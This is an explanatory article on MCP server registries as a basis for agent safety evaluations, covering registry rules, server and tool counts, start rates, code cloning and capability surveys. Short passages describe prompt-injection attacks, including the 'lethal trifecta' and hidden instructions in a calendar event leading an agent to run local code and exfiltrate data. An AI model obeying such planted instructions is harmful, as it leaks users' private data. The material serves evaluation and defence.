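# Public MCP server registries as a sample of real agent tool configurations

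## Servers, tools, registries and configurations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A language model on its own only produces text. To read a file, query a database or send an email, it needs software that turns some of that text into actions. Developers usually call an application an agent if a model picks such actions in it step after step. Before MCP, developers connected each application to each service by hand. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an early survey, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that every connection needed its own authentication, data conversion and error handling, and that a plugin built for one company's store did not work in another's. Under MCP, a developer writes one program, called an MCP server, that any application supporting the protocol can use.

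Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that the main MCP software kits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated builds inflate download counts, so they can't be used to estimate the number of users, but the growth is clear. Anyone can publish a server, and public catalogues, called registries, now list tens of thousands. Researchers have begun to use these registries to study what agents can do.

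### From a question to a tool call

The AI application that connects to MCP servers is the host. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, is one; the code editor Cursor is another. A host needs a list of the servers it should use, and usually finds it in a file. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that 85.2% store the list this way, although no common name for the file has emerged. A short configuration file for Claude Desktop, cut down from an example in the Model Context Protocol's user documentation, looks like this:

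```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "/Users/username/Desktop"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The word "filesystem" is only a label. The command `npx` fetches a package from npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and runs it; `-y` skips the installation prompt. The next line is the package name, and the last is the folder that the server may open. If the user replaces that folder with the root of the disk, the same published server lets the model read or overwrite far more files, and this change isn't visible in the package on npm.

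Suppose the file also has an entry for a weather server, and the user asks whether it is raining in New York. The host starts the server's program or contacts it over the internet. Until July 2026, the two sides then had to exchange opening messages and could keep a session open. The current specification drops both, so every request now carries all the information it needs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host may check which features the server supports before it sends a `tools/list` request, to which the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. The host places these definitions next to the user's question in the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. The host sends this choice to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server looks up the weather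 and returns a line of text, which the host adds to the context. The model then either answers the user or picks another tool.

Unless the host requires a person's approval, the model decides which tool runs and when, a choice that programmers make in ordinary software. The specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the mechanism to the host. Only 37.2% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied ask for approval before running a tool. Among their examples, NextChat logs the model's request and passes it straight to the server, while ChatMCP opens a dialog box that the user must accept or cancel.

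### What a tool definition contains

The definition below adapts the weather example from the *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol specification and adds two safety annotations.

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the present weather in one place",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {
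        "description": "A town, or its postal code",
        "type": "string"
      }
    }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool within its server. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, so the host has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. The description explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The model selects tools mainly by their descriptions, because it does not normally see their code. The input schema specifies each argument's name and type and whether it is required. It constrains the form of a call much more than its effect. Another example in the specification, `execute_sql`, takes a database query as a string, which could either read a table or delete it.

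Safety annotations are optional labels on tools. A Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026 explains the four that bear on risk: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties, such as the web. If a label is missing, as it often is, the host should assume the worst. The server's author supplies the labels, and the protocol doesn't check them. An author can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so hosts must not rely on annotations from servers they have no other reason to trust. A survey that sorts tools by annotation therefore measures what authors declare, which may differ from what the tools do.

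### Local and remote servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes two kinds of server: a process on the user's machine and a service at a web address. The filesystem server above is the first kind. It runs with the user's access to files, network and credentials, so a flaw in its code can compromise the user's computer. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and typically acts on something the user keeps there, such as a mailbox or a company's project tracker.

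Anyone can download the package of a public local server, read its code and run it in isolation. The code of a remote server may be secret, in which case a researcher can only connect to the server and request its list of tools. The specification lets a server vary this list with the caller's permissions, so a researcher without an account may receive a shorter list than a paying customer does, or an empty one.

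### What the official registry stores

An author who writes a weather server in JavaScript will probably keep the source code in a GitHub repository. The installable package, `weather-mcp`, goes to npm, or to PyPI if the server is written in Python. Both indexes also host packages unrelated to MCP. The author can then submit an entry to the official MCP registry, which holds no code. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the entry links "weather v1.2.0" to the npm package. Marketplaces such as Glama, Smithery, PulseMCP and MCP.so may also list the server, with their own categories, ratings or instructions. The same server can therefore appear in four kinds of place, and a study that merges the lists without matching their entries will count it several times.

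The official registry opened in September 2025 and is still in preview. Its operators warn that they may reset the data. They built it as a shared source for marketplaces and other catalogues to copy from, not for hosts to read directly. At launch, the Model Context Protocol team (2025) described the contents as "self-reported information" from server maintainers. Each entry gives the server's name, version and description, the package or remote address where it can be found, and any settings needed to start it.

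The official registry does not list the tools that servers provide. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A survey of what servers can do therefore has to use other sources, each with drawbacks. Documentation covers only the tools that the author thought to mention. A live server returns its exact definitions, but the researcher must first get it running, which often requires a password or a paid account. Source code is easier to collect in bulk but harder to interpret. Kraishan used source code and could fetch it for 66.3% of the servers. Pattern matching on the 13,051 repositories behind those servers recovered 69,027 tool declarations, all from 4,238 repositories, about a third of the total. Some companies sell the results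 of similar work. PolicyLayer, for example, advertises a catalogue with every tool and parameter of the servers it tracks. Such data will lack anything the company's collection method missed.

To publish in the official registry, a publisher mainly has to prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, a package on npm or PyPI must also repeat that name, so that nobody can register a stranger's package as their own. The server must be open to the public in some form. This excludes servers on companies' internal networks, and with them much of what businesses build for their own agents.

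The moderation rules are permissive. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They leave servers that are buggy, have security holes or duplicate other servers, and they advise anyone who uses the data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove an entry, they set its status to "deleted", but any program that downloads the registry can normally still read its contents.

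According to the Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers cannot withdraw an entry or edit a published version; they can only add a new version. Some new versions change only the description, which the protocol's guidance on versions allows for. Several names can also point to one remote address, and the protocol's guide to remote servers warns against assuming that a shared address means a shared owner. The number of version records can therefore differ from the number of software releases, and the number of names only approximates the number of servers.

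Other catalogues have different entry rules. MCP Servers, a community marketplace with more than 9,800 entries, takes submissions, marks some servers as official and sells prominent placement on its front page. Anthropic runs a directory for its own users and reserves the right to refuse or remove any server. Stacklok, a software company, scores candidates for its registry on criteria that include an open-source licence, GitHub stars and signs of active maintenance. Servers sampled from Stacklok's registry will look better maintained than those from the official registry, and the difference will reflect the entry rules as much as the state of MCP servers in general.

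### Why evaluators want real tools

Safety evaluators test whether an agent does harm, whether by accident, on a malicious user's orders, or because an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads. The agent's tools limit the harm it can do. A model whose only tool reports the weather cannot empty a bank account, while one with an unrestricted command line can do nearly anything its user could do at the keyboard. An evaluator who invents the tools for a test sets this limit by guesswork. Invented tools may have clearer descriptions and fewer overlapping functions than deployed ones, or they may give the agent a dangerous power that few real agents have. Either way, it is hard to know what the failure rate in the test implies for agents in use.

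Kraishan makes a similar complaint about security research on MCP, where many papers show in the laboratory that an attack can work. Without figures for the whole population of servers, nobody can tell whether the attack exploits a common condition or a rare one.

Combinations of tools can also be dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out. Language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an email, so an attacker who controls such text may get the agent to fetch the private data and send it elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol's blog cites a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had a calendar server and a separate tool that ran code on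 the local machine. A survey of either type of tool alone would have missed the weakness, because it depended on the agent having both. The natural unit of study is therefore the agent's whole configuration: its servers with their settings and credentials, the tools built into the host, and the rules for approval.

In statistics, the population is everything researchers want to learn about, the sampling frame is the list they draw from, and the sample is the part they draw and examine. For example, if the population is a city's residents and the frame is a telephone directory, the frame leaves out people without a listed number and includes some who have moved away. Drawing a larger sample from the same directory corrects neither problem.

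Even a complete count of a registry does not show which servers people use. Kraishan asks how common weaknesses are among "servers users actually install", and answers with a census of the official registry. The census describes the registry as thoroughly as its data allow, apart from the servers whose code was out of reach. Applying its results to installed servers means assuming that the two groups have similar weaknesses, because the census counts a server that nobody has ever run the same as one on a million machines. An evaluator who wants to sample configurations has a further problem, because the registry lists servers one at a time. A random draw from the official registry is at least something that a developer once chose to publish, but it is unclear what else it represents.

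## How many servers are published and how many run

Published figures for the number of MCP servers range from about 8,000 to more than 400,000. Some of the spread is due to growth, since the surveys date from different months of 2025 and 2026, but most of it is due to surveys counting different things. For example, if the weather server is listed in five marketplaces, it counts as five servers in a survey that adds up marketplace entries, as one in a survey that follows the links to a single GitHub repository, and as none in a survey that counts only servers that launch, if its package no longer installs. If its code defines `get_weather` and two other functions, a survey of source code counts three tools whether or not the program can start.

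Researchers use "server" to mean three different things, sometimes in the same table, and they also count tools. A listing is one entry in one catalogue. A unique project is one body of code, which most surveys identify by its repository address. A server that starts is a program that someone has launched and that has responded over MCP.

### How the counts shrink

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) has the largest collection, gathered from 17 marketplaces. Two papers describe MCPZoo, a set of servers that its makers keep running so that other researchers can connect to them. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the December 2025 release, and *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) covers a second release from July 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from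 the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub and the marketplace Smithery. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of these surveys, crawled six marketplaces between July and September 2025.

| Survey | Collected | After checks and merging | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, September 2025 | 16,950 server entries | 8,060 valid servers | no test |
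| Wu and colleagues, December 2025 | 129,059 listings | 56,053 distinct servers | 16,356 after repair |
| Stein, March 2026 | 73,338 candidates | 19,388 verified servers | no test |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | 113,927 listings | 64,611 distinct servers | 37,288 after repair |
| Tang and colleagues, October 2026 | 414,733 records | 368,754 valid listings, then 124,267 unique projects | no test |

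The 8,401 valid projects that Guo and colleagues often cite include 341 client applications, which connect to servers but offer no tools of their own. In a table comparing their dataset with earlier ones, Tang and colleagues list 368,754 for their own and 19,388 for Stein's. The first figure is the number of listings, while the second is the number of servers left after merging and filtering, so the two collections are closer in size than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues' dataset has about six times as many unique projects as Stein's.

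Tool counts depend on where the researcher looks for tools. Tang and colleagues searched source code with programs that recognise 56 ways of declaring a tool in seven programming languages. They found 1,328,233 tools in the 110,482 projects those languages cover, about 12 per project. Stein counted the tools described in documentation and found 177,436, about nine per server. Neither count required a working server.

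### What each filter removes

A record passed the check by Tang and colleagues only if it led to a GitHub repository that still existed and contained code as well as documentation. Overall, 89% of records passed, but only 2,906 of the 10,338 from Smithery and 57 of the 15,049 from a marketplace called AgentForge did. Smithery also hosts servers on its own machines, so many of its failed entries may be working remote services whose owners publish no code. This kind of check therefore excludes closed-source services that agents can use, along with dead links.

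Stein required at least one GitHub star, a bookmark that any user can give to a repository. This removes most projects that only their author has noticed (authors can star their own work) and many that are new. A language model then removed documentation and unrelated code. Finally, Stein kept only servers whose description or README, the introductory text file in a repository, clearly defined their tools. This excludes servers whose tools are described only in the code, which Tang and colleagues observe is common. About a quarter of the candidates remained. They probably resemble the servers that people install more closely than a random listing does, because they have been noticed and documented, but one star is very weak evidence of use.

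Guo and colleagues came closer to judging quality. They excluded repositories with only an initial commit and an empty README, forks (copies of another repository) without any changes of their own, and projects that matched a standard template. They flagged for review any project with fewer than five source files. They also excluded anything without a change in the past 12 months. The protocol was only ten months old when the crawl ended, so this last rule can only have excluded repositories that predated it. The paper nevertheless reports that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for more than a year. The rule should have excluded these servers, and their last changes would have come before MCP existed, which suggests that some of the 8,060 were not MCP servers at all.

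Results for a single marketplace, MCP Market, show most clearly how much the definition of "valid" matters. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested its links in the early summer of 2025 and found 3.3% of them dead and no empty repositories. A few weeks later, Guo and colleagues accepted only 26.4% of its server entries. In 2026, Tang and colleagues accepted 94%. The marketplace had roughly doubled in size by then, but the swing from 97% to 26% and back to 94% must mostly reflect each study's rules for what counts as valid. So the finding often cited from Guo and colleagues, that over half of listings are invalid or low-value, mainly concerns thin, copied or template code, with dead links accounting for little of it. A thin project may still work, since the weather server, for example, could easily fit in one file.

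Tang and colleagues also merged all listings with the same repository address into one project, which left about one project for every three valid listings. The Chinese marketplace mcpmarket.cn contributed 134,905 valid listings, more than the number of unique projects in the whole collection, so it almost certainly lists many repositories more than once. Merging by address undercounts servers when one repository holds several, and overcounts them when a repository is copied to a new address.

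After cleaning up the addresses, Wu and colleagues also converted text from each project's code and configuration files into numerical vectors, grouped projects with similar vectors, and kept one from each group. This removes forks and pasted copies as well as repeated listings. Between the two MCPZoo releases, the number of listings fell by about 15,000 while the number of distinct servers rose by about 8,500. The ecosystem was growing quickly at the time, so the fall in listings must have come from a change in how the listings were collected or cleaned.

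### Two counts of the same registry in the same month

Counts of the official registry avoid most of these problems because it is a single catalogue that anyone can download in full. But the counts go out of date quickly. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) downloaded every page of the registry on 14 July 2026 and again on 22 August. Afsar found 16,548 unique servers the first time and 24,135 the second, an increase of 46% in 39 days, or about 195 servers a day.

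If another team reported 21,643 servers, also for August 2026, the two totals would differ by 2,492 servers, or more than 10%. Growth could explain the gap even if neither team missed part of the registry. At the average rate, the registry adds that many servers in about 13 days, so a complete sweep on or around 9 August should have returned roughly the smaller number. A total for this registry therefore needs the day of the count, not just the month, and needs to specify whether it counts server names or version records. Kraishan's 72,606 version records, from the same August, come to roughly three for each server name.

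The mix of servers changed along with the total. Between July and August, servers available only at a remote address rose from 42.6% of the registry to 49.7%, while those available only as a package to install locally fell from 50.4% to 43.6%. Afsar rightly declines to call two snapshots a trend, but a method that can only launch local packages reached a smaller share of the registry in August.

The choice of catalogue also goes out of date. Stein preferred Smithery partly because the official registry was about a tenth of Smithery's size in February 2026. By August, the official registry listed more than twice as many servers as the 10,338 records that Tang and colleagues obtained from Smithery.

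### Repairing servers until they run

Before a server project on GitHub can run, it may need a particular version of a programming language, libraries that conflict with one another, a database, or a password. Wu and colleagues used an automated agent to build the servers. The agent read a project's code, worked out what it depended on, and wrote instructions for building a Docker image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. If the build failed, the agent read the error log, changed the instructions and tried again, until the build succeeded or it reached a retry limit.

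The team counted a server as running only if its image started and returned a list of tools, because a program can build successfully and then crash on a missing setting or on a file path that existed only on its author's computer. In December 2025, 16,356 of 56,053 distinct servers (29%) passed this test. For the July 2026 release, Chen and colleagues used several cooperating agents that also diagnosed and repaired faults appearing after launch. In that release, 37,288 of 64,611 servers (58%) ran.

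Better repair probably explains a good part of that rise, though the mix of projects also changed. The 58% estimates how many projects a patient engineer could get working, but someone who copies the installation command from a marketplace page gets the server as its author left it. Repaired servers are very useful to an evaluator who needs thousands of tools that respond to calls, but an unknown number of them would have failed on a user's machine, so counting them could overstate what agents can reach.

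### A random draw without repair

Afsar measured how many servers start as published, which MCPZoo's repairs obscure. The sampling frame was the 7,258 active entries in the August sweep that declared an npm package and were designed to run as a local process. A program put these in a fixed order, shuffled them and picked 400, so each server had an equal chance of selection. Afsar published the random seed and a hash of the list, so anyone can repeat the draw and check that they have the same list.

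Each of the 400 got one attempt. Afsar's program launched the package with `npx`, the command in the configuration file shown earlier, and tried to complete the handshake (the opening exchange in older versions of the protocol). If that worked, the program requested the list of tools and checked that their input schemas were well formed. It supplied no passwords or keys, repaired nothing, and called no tool that could change anything. The results were:

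- 195 servers (48.8%) completed the handshake.
- 150 (37.5%) failed it.
- 53 (13.3%) needed credentials.
- 2 (0.5%) had packages that were no longer available.

With a sample of 400, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so between 44% and 54% of the 7,258 servers in the frame would start under these conditions. The midpoint is about 3,500 servers.

Missing credentials, the usual explanation for why researchers cannot run public servers, account for a quarter of the failures here. Even if all 53 of those servers had started with the right credentials, the start rate would have reached only 62%. Among the servers that did start, none of the 2,766 tools had a serious error in its schema.

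Afsar also ran the program on a curated set of 24 reference and popular community servers. Sixteen started (66.7%), a rate 17.9 points higher than in the random draw. Afsar treats this gap as a measure of how curation affects the start rate. A higher rate is plausible, since people who pick servers by hand tend to pick ones that work, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 95% interval for 16 out of 24 is about 47% to 82%, so another curator's list could easily have shown no gap, or one twice as large. Safety annotations were also more common in the curated set than in the random draw.

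Because the program tried each server only once, 48.8% is a low estimate of how many could start. It launched several packages at once and stopped any that exceeded a time limit, which included downloading and installing the package, so a slow download looked the same as a broken server. Some of the 150 may also have lacked only a setting, such as a database address, and exited without reporting the problem. A server that supports only the July 2026 specification would fail too, because that version has no handshake, although few developers can have dropped support for older versions within weeks. A second attempt a day later, with a longer time limit, would show how many failures were temporary.

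The sampling frame is the more serious limit. It covers 30% of the registry (Afsar's own figure, 30.7%, uses a slightly larger count of 7,414 servers), and its share is falling, from 35% in July. It leaves out all remote servers, Python packages and container images, and there is no good reason to expect the same start rate among them. A remote server cannot fail because of the user's setup, but it can be offline or closed to the public. Multiplying the registry's 24,135 servers by 48.8% would therefore be a mistake. Doing so with Tang and colleagues' 124,267 projects would be a worse one, because they come from different catalogues with different rules.

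The sample shows that a large share of one important group of published servers does not work for anyone who only follows the installation instructions. A survey based only on source code or documentation still counts all of these servers' tools.

### Copied code and original wording

Because some servers copy code from others, an agent tested on 400 servers may face fewer than 400 separate cases. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for copied code in 7,508 MCP repositories from three marketplaces, after merging listings that pointed to the same repository. The main analysis excluded pairs of repositories by the same developer.

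They compared every remaining pair with two measures. One is Jaccard similarity, which takes the set of distinct words and symbols in each repository and divides the number the two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two repositories with 100 distinct words each must have 89 in common to reach 80%. The other measure, ssdeep, compares compressed fingerprints of the files and gives a high score when both contain the same long stretches of code in the same order. It can detect a copy in which someone has renamed many variables in a few places.

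At a score of 80 or above, Jaccard similarity flagged 758 pairs involving 441 repositories, and ssdeep flagged 517 pairs involving 391. That is 5% to 6% of the repositories. The largest group of linked repositories had 38 members. High scores can also come from shared libraries or standard start-up code, so the team read 20 random pairs from each score range to check for copied logic. Among the high-scoring pairs, they confirmed 12 of 20 from Jaccard and 17 of 20 from ssdeep as clones.

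The 60% and 85% in the paper's abstract are the shares of suspicious pairs that turned out to be real copies, based on 20 pairs each. They do not mean that most MCP servers are copies. Kim and colleagues call cloning "pervasive and severe", which is stronger than 5% to 6% of repositories would justify.

However, the 80-point threshold misses many clones. The team read 20 of the 107,481 pairs that scored between 40 and 60 on the Jaccard measure, and 5 were clones. Even the low end of the paper's confidence interval, 11%, implies about 12,000 cloned pairs in that range, many times more than above the threshold. It is hard to say how many repositories this adds, because ten copies of one template make 45 pairs. The true share of repositories with copied code is probably well above 6%, but nobody has measured it.

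Afsar examined the wording of tools instead of their code, and found almost no copying between authors. For each of the 2,766 tools from the 195 running servers, Afsar joined the name to the description. Only ten were exact repeats. Afsar then scored the similarity of the rest from 0 to 1 by the words and two-word phrases they share, with rare words counting for more. At a threshold of 0.70, 2.8% of tools had a near-duplicate, and in every case it was on the same server, as with families like `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x`. Across servers the rate was zero. (Afsar made this measurement in order to compare real tools with those in benchmarks.)

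One way to reconcile the two studies is that people copy code and rewrite the descriptions, a possibility that Afsar raises. Another is that Afsar's sample was too small to contain both halves of a copied pair. Suppose 6% of the 7,258 servers in the frame each had one copy elsewhere in it. Among 195 servers picked at random, the expected number whose copy is also among the 195 is

$$195 \times 0.06 \times \frac{194}{7257} \approx 0.3$$

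So the most likely result would be no copied pairs, even with copying at the level Kim and colleagues found above their threshold. Large families of copies would be easier to detect, and Afsar's finding of no copied pairs is some evidence against them. Afsar also checked whether copies were among the servers that failed to start and found no sign of it, though that test had little power. The finding that independent authors word their tools differently holds for this sample, but extending it to the registry would require a much larger one.

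Whether copies matter depends on the purpose of the study. If a study estimates what share of a registry has some flaw, a simple random sample gives the right answer with the copies included, because they are part of the registry. If it estimates how often developers make a mistake, 38 copies of one faulty template are closer to one observation than to 38. If it tunes an agent or a defence on some servers and tests it on others, copies that appear in both sets will make the agent or defence look better than it is. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping related repositories together when splitting a dataset, which seems like the minimum a benchmark should do.

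Whether two servers count as separate cases also depends on the test. A model does not normally see a tool's code, so two servers with the same code but different descriptions are separate cases in a test of how a model chooses tools. They are one case in a test of whether an attacker can exploit the server's code. The reverse is true of two servers with the same descriptions but different code.

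Tools are even less independent than servers. In Kim and colleagues' data, the ten most prolific developers own 2.6% of the repositories and 27.6% of the tools. The median server in Afsar's sample offers 8 tools, but one offers 300 and another 122, and together those two supply 15% of the sample's tools. A percentage of tools can shift noticeably if a draw includes or misses one such server. It is safer to calculate the figure per server as well, and to treat the number of servers as the sample size.

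Finally, independent developers often build the same thing. Tang and colleagues sorted their tools into 58,915 narrow functions and found that 98.5% of tools share a function with at least one other. For example, eighteen tools from different servers send an email through Gmail, under names such as `send_via_gmail` and `gmail_send_email`. Their code and wording may be entirely different, but an agent can do the same harm by misusing any of them, so all eighteen could count as one case in a test of consequences.

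### Servers found by scanning the internet

Some researchers bypass catalogues and look for servers that answer on the public internet. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, for traces of the protocol and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address an MCP handshake, and 7,973 answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were real MCP servers.

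Unlike a registry survey, an internet scan starts with servers that are running, including some that no author meant to publish. Zhou and colleagues found one that gave any caller access to more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database. No registry would list it. But a scan misses local servers, which have no internet address, and anything behind a company firewall. Many of the open servers that the team inspected were also tests and demonstrations.

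Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of internet address and port as a server, so a service with several addresses was counted more than once. When they later reviewed 1,118 of these servers for detailed testing, they set aside 387 as redundant, mostly because several addresses led to the same service. If the rest of the 7,973 resemble that group, the number of separate services is closer to 5,000.

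Scans also produce very different counts of remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including marketplaces, package indexes, web certificate records and the same two search engines. Four runs in July 2026, with up to 4,110 candidate addresses each, confirmed 640 servers, many of which disappeared within days. The paper also cites a May 2026 count by Censys, another internet search engine, of more than 21,000 public MCP addresses. The figure of 640 therefore reflects what one search procedure could find and confirm more than how many remote servers exist.

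## How many servers reach files, the shell, the network or payments

These counts don't measure how much damage an agent could do with the servers. To estimate that, researchers have to establish what each server can do, and they use three definitions of "can do". At the code level, a server can delete files if its source code contains an operation that deletes them. At the tool level, it can delete files if one of its tools lets the model request a deletion. At the run level, it can delete files if someone has called the tool and a file has disappeared. A server can meet one definition without meeting another, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

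### Three hard cases

The weather server's code sends a request over the internet, so a code-level survey counts it among the servers that reach the network, and a test run would record the traffic. But the developer wrote the web address into the code, and the model supplies only a location. An attacker who planted instructions in the model's context could not make the tool contact a machine the attacker chose. At worst, the model could enter a password as the location, which would send the password to the weather company. A tool that fetches any address the model supplies carries a much greater risk of leaks, though its code may contain the same network call.

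The filesystem server in the configuration file shown earlier gives access to one folder, the user's desktop. Its tools for reading and writing files take a path as an argument, so the tool definitions alone suggest access to the whole disk, but a check inside the server rejects paths outside the permitted folder. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a past flaw in this check. It compared only the beginning of the path with the permitted one, so it would have accepted a neighbouring folder called `/Users/username/Desktop-old`. The surest way to learn what the model can reach is to run the server with the user's settings and try such a path.

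A model with a database tool such as `execute_sql` can delete a table even if the tool's code contains no reference to deletion. Whether the deletion succeeds depends on the database account in the user's configuration, since a read-only account can't delete tables. Tang and colleagues list `execute_sql`, `run_sql` and `execute_query` as examples of tools with the same function. That grouping makes sense for an agent that needs to replace a broken tool, but two tools in the group may differ completely in what they can destroy.

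### Operations in the source code

The largest counts for the network and the shell come from the code level. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the source code of 2,562 servers from MCP Market. Their program parsed each file, picked out the function calls and compared them with a list of security-relevant operations. Where a file would not parse, the program matched text patterns instead. The results, from July 2025, were:

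- network operations, such as opening a connection, in 1,438 servers (56%)
- system operations, such as starting another program, in 1,237 (48%)
- file operations in 613 (24%)
- direct memory operations in 25 (1%)

The system category, which includes 48% of servers, covers more than giving the model a shell, a command line that accepts any instruction. It also covers access to system configuration and changes to environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to a program. A server that starts another program may only ever start that one. For example, the team examined a blog publisher that runs the version-control program `git` to post articles. Its developer presumably meant the model only to publish posts. The server did not clean its input, so an attacker could have slipped in other commands, but that is a flaw rather than a feature the server offers. Some of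 the operations may also be in code that no tool calls.

The 48% figure does not measure how many agents have a shell. An agent gains these powers from the 1,237 servers only if its user installs one, and many agents already have a shell because coding assistants often include one.

The search also missed operations because it skipped third-party libraries. It found network operations in only 12 of the 28 servers in the browser automation category, although a server that controls a web browser reaches the network. In most of the other 16, a library or the browser itself presumably makes the connection. The 24% figure for files is probably too low for the same reason.

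Li and colleagues also conclude that obscure servers use dangerous operations more than popular ones do, because projects with 0 to 10 GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls" and projects with more stars for far fewer. But the totals in that table add up to 2,562, the number of servers, and each column adds up to the number of servers with that kind of operation. The table must therefore count servers, not calls, and 1,837 is simply the number of servers with 0 to 10 stars. Dividing each cell by its row total reverses the conclusion:

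| GitHub stars | Servers | With system operations | With file operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 93% | 67% |

Popular projects are probably bigger, and a search is more likely to find a match in a bigger program. This is a general weakness of code-level counts, because a large repository that contains one small MCP server looks powerful even if the server's tools do very little.

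A survey's results can depend as much on the choice of scanner as on the choice of servers. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares two methods on nine deliberately flawed servers. Static analysis, which reads code without running it, missed all seven JavaScript servers. The researchers detected all seven when they ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that records what a program does. Tests on nine artificial servers cannot establish an error rate for real ones. But about half of the projects in the collection by Tang and colleagues use JavaScript or the closely related TypeScript, so a scanner with a similar weakness would badly distort a survey.

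### What the tools offer the model

Stein sorted each documented tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read or retrieve data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning aids, process information. Action tools change something outside the model, such as a file, a calendar or a bank balance.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools. For each one, it received the name, description and input schema, plus a summary of the server's README. It had to return the number of one of eleven subcategories, or "None" if the case was unclear. The prompt included a few solved examples, which classified `get_database_records` as perception, `calculate_statistics` as reasoning and `execute_trade` as action.

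To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning. They sorted samples of 100 without seeing the model's answers. According to the appendix, eight labelled tools and six labelled whole servers. They agreed with the model on the direct effect in 81% of cases. In 85% of those cases they also agreed on the subcategory, so the full label matched about 69% of the time (0.81 × 0.85).

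Some agreement happens by luck, since two people who label at random will sometimes pick the same category. Stein therefore also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the raters agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.7 for the direct effect, which is good for a judgment of this kind, and 0.5 for the subcategories.

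Of the published tools, 50.6% were classified as perception, 13.4% as reasoning and 36.0% as action. About one label in five is disputed, so these percentages are not accurate to a decimal place. The order of the three categories is probably right, because the errors would have to run mostly in one direction to change it. Weighting the tools by downloads roughly reverses the shares of perception and action.

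Of the 19,388 servers, 11,174 (58%) have at least one action tool, because most servers mix reading with writing. An evaluator who samples tools at random will get mostly read-only ones, even though most servers can change something. Hosts connect to servers, not to single tools, so the server figure is more relevant to what an agent could do.

These categories can't be used to count the tools that reach files, because they split those tools across three groups. Tools that read files count as perception, and tools that edit them count as action. Memory tools, which let an agent keep notes between sessions, count as reasoning, although some of them save the notes to disk. The code subcategory of action is also too broad to count shells, because it includes both tools that edit text files and tools that execute any program the model writes. Computer use, meaning control of a mouse, a desktop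 or a web browser, has its own subcategory. However, Stein charts the subcategories by share of downloads, which can't be used to estimate their share of published tools.

The nearest substitute is a separate label for general-purpose tools, which give access to an unconstrained environment. These include tools for browser control, web scraping, generic file access and running arbitrary commands, but not tools tied to one company's service. Stein labelled whole servers and applied each server's label to all its tools. The general-purpose label covers about 21% of the servers but only 14.3% of the tools, or roughly six tools per general-purpose server and ten per narrow one. A tool that runs any command makes most other tools on the same server unnecessary, so counting tools understates how common this kind of access is.

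The general-purpose label is also less reliable. Six raters agreed with the model on 72% of servers, with a kappa of 0.3. This is partly because the right label can depend on settings outside the documentation, such as the folder the user gives the filesystem server.

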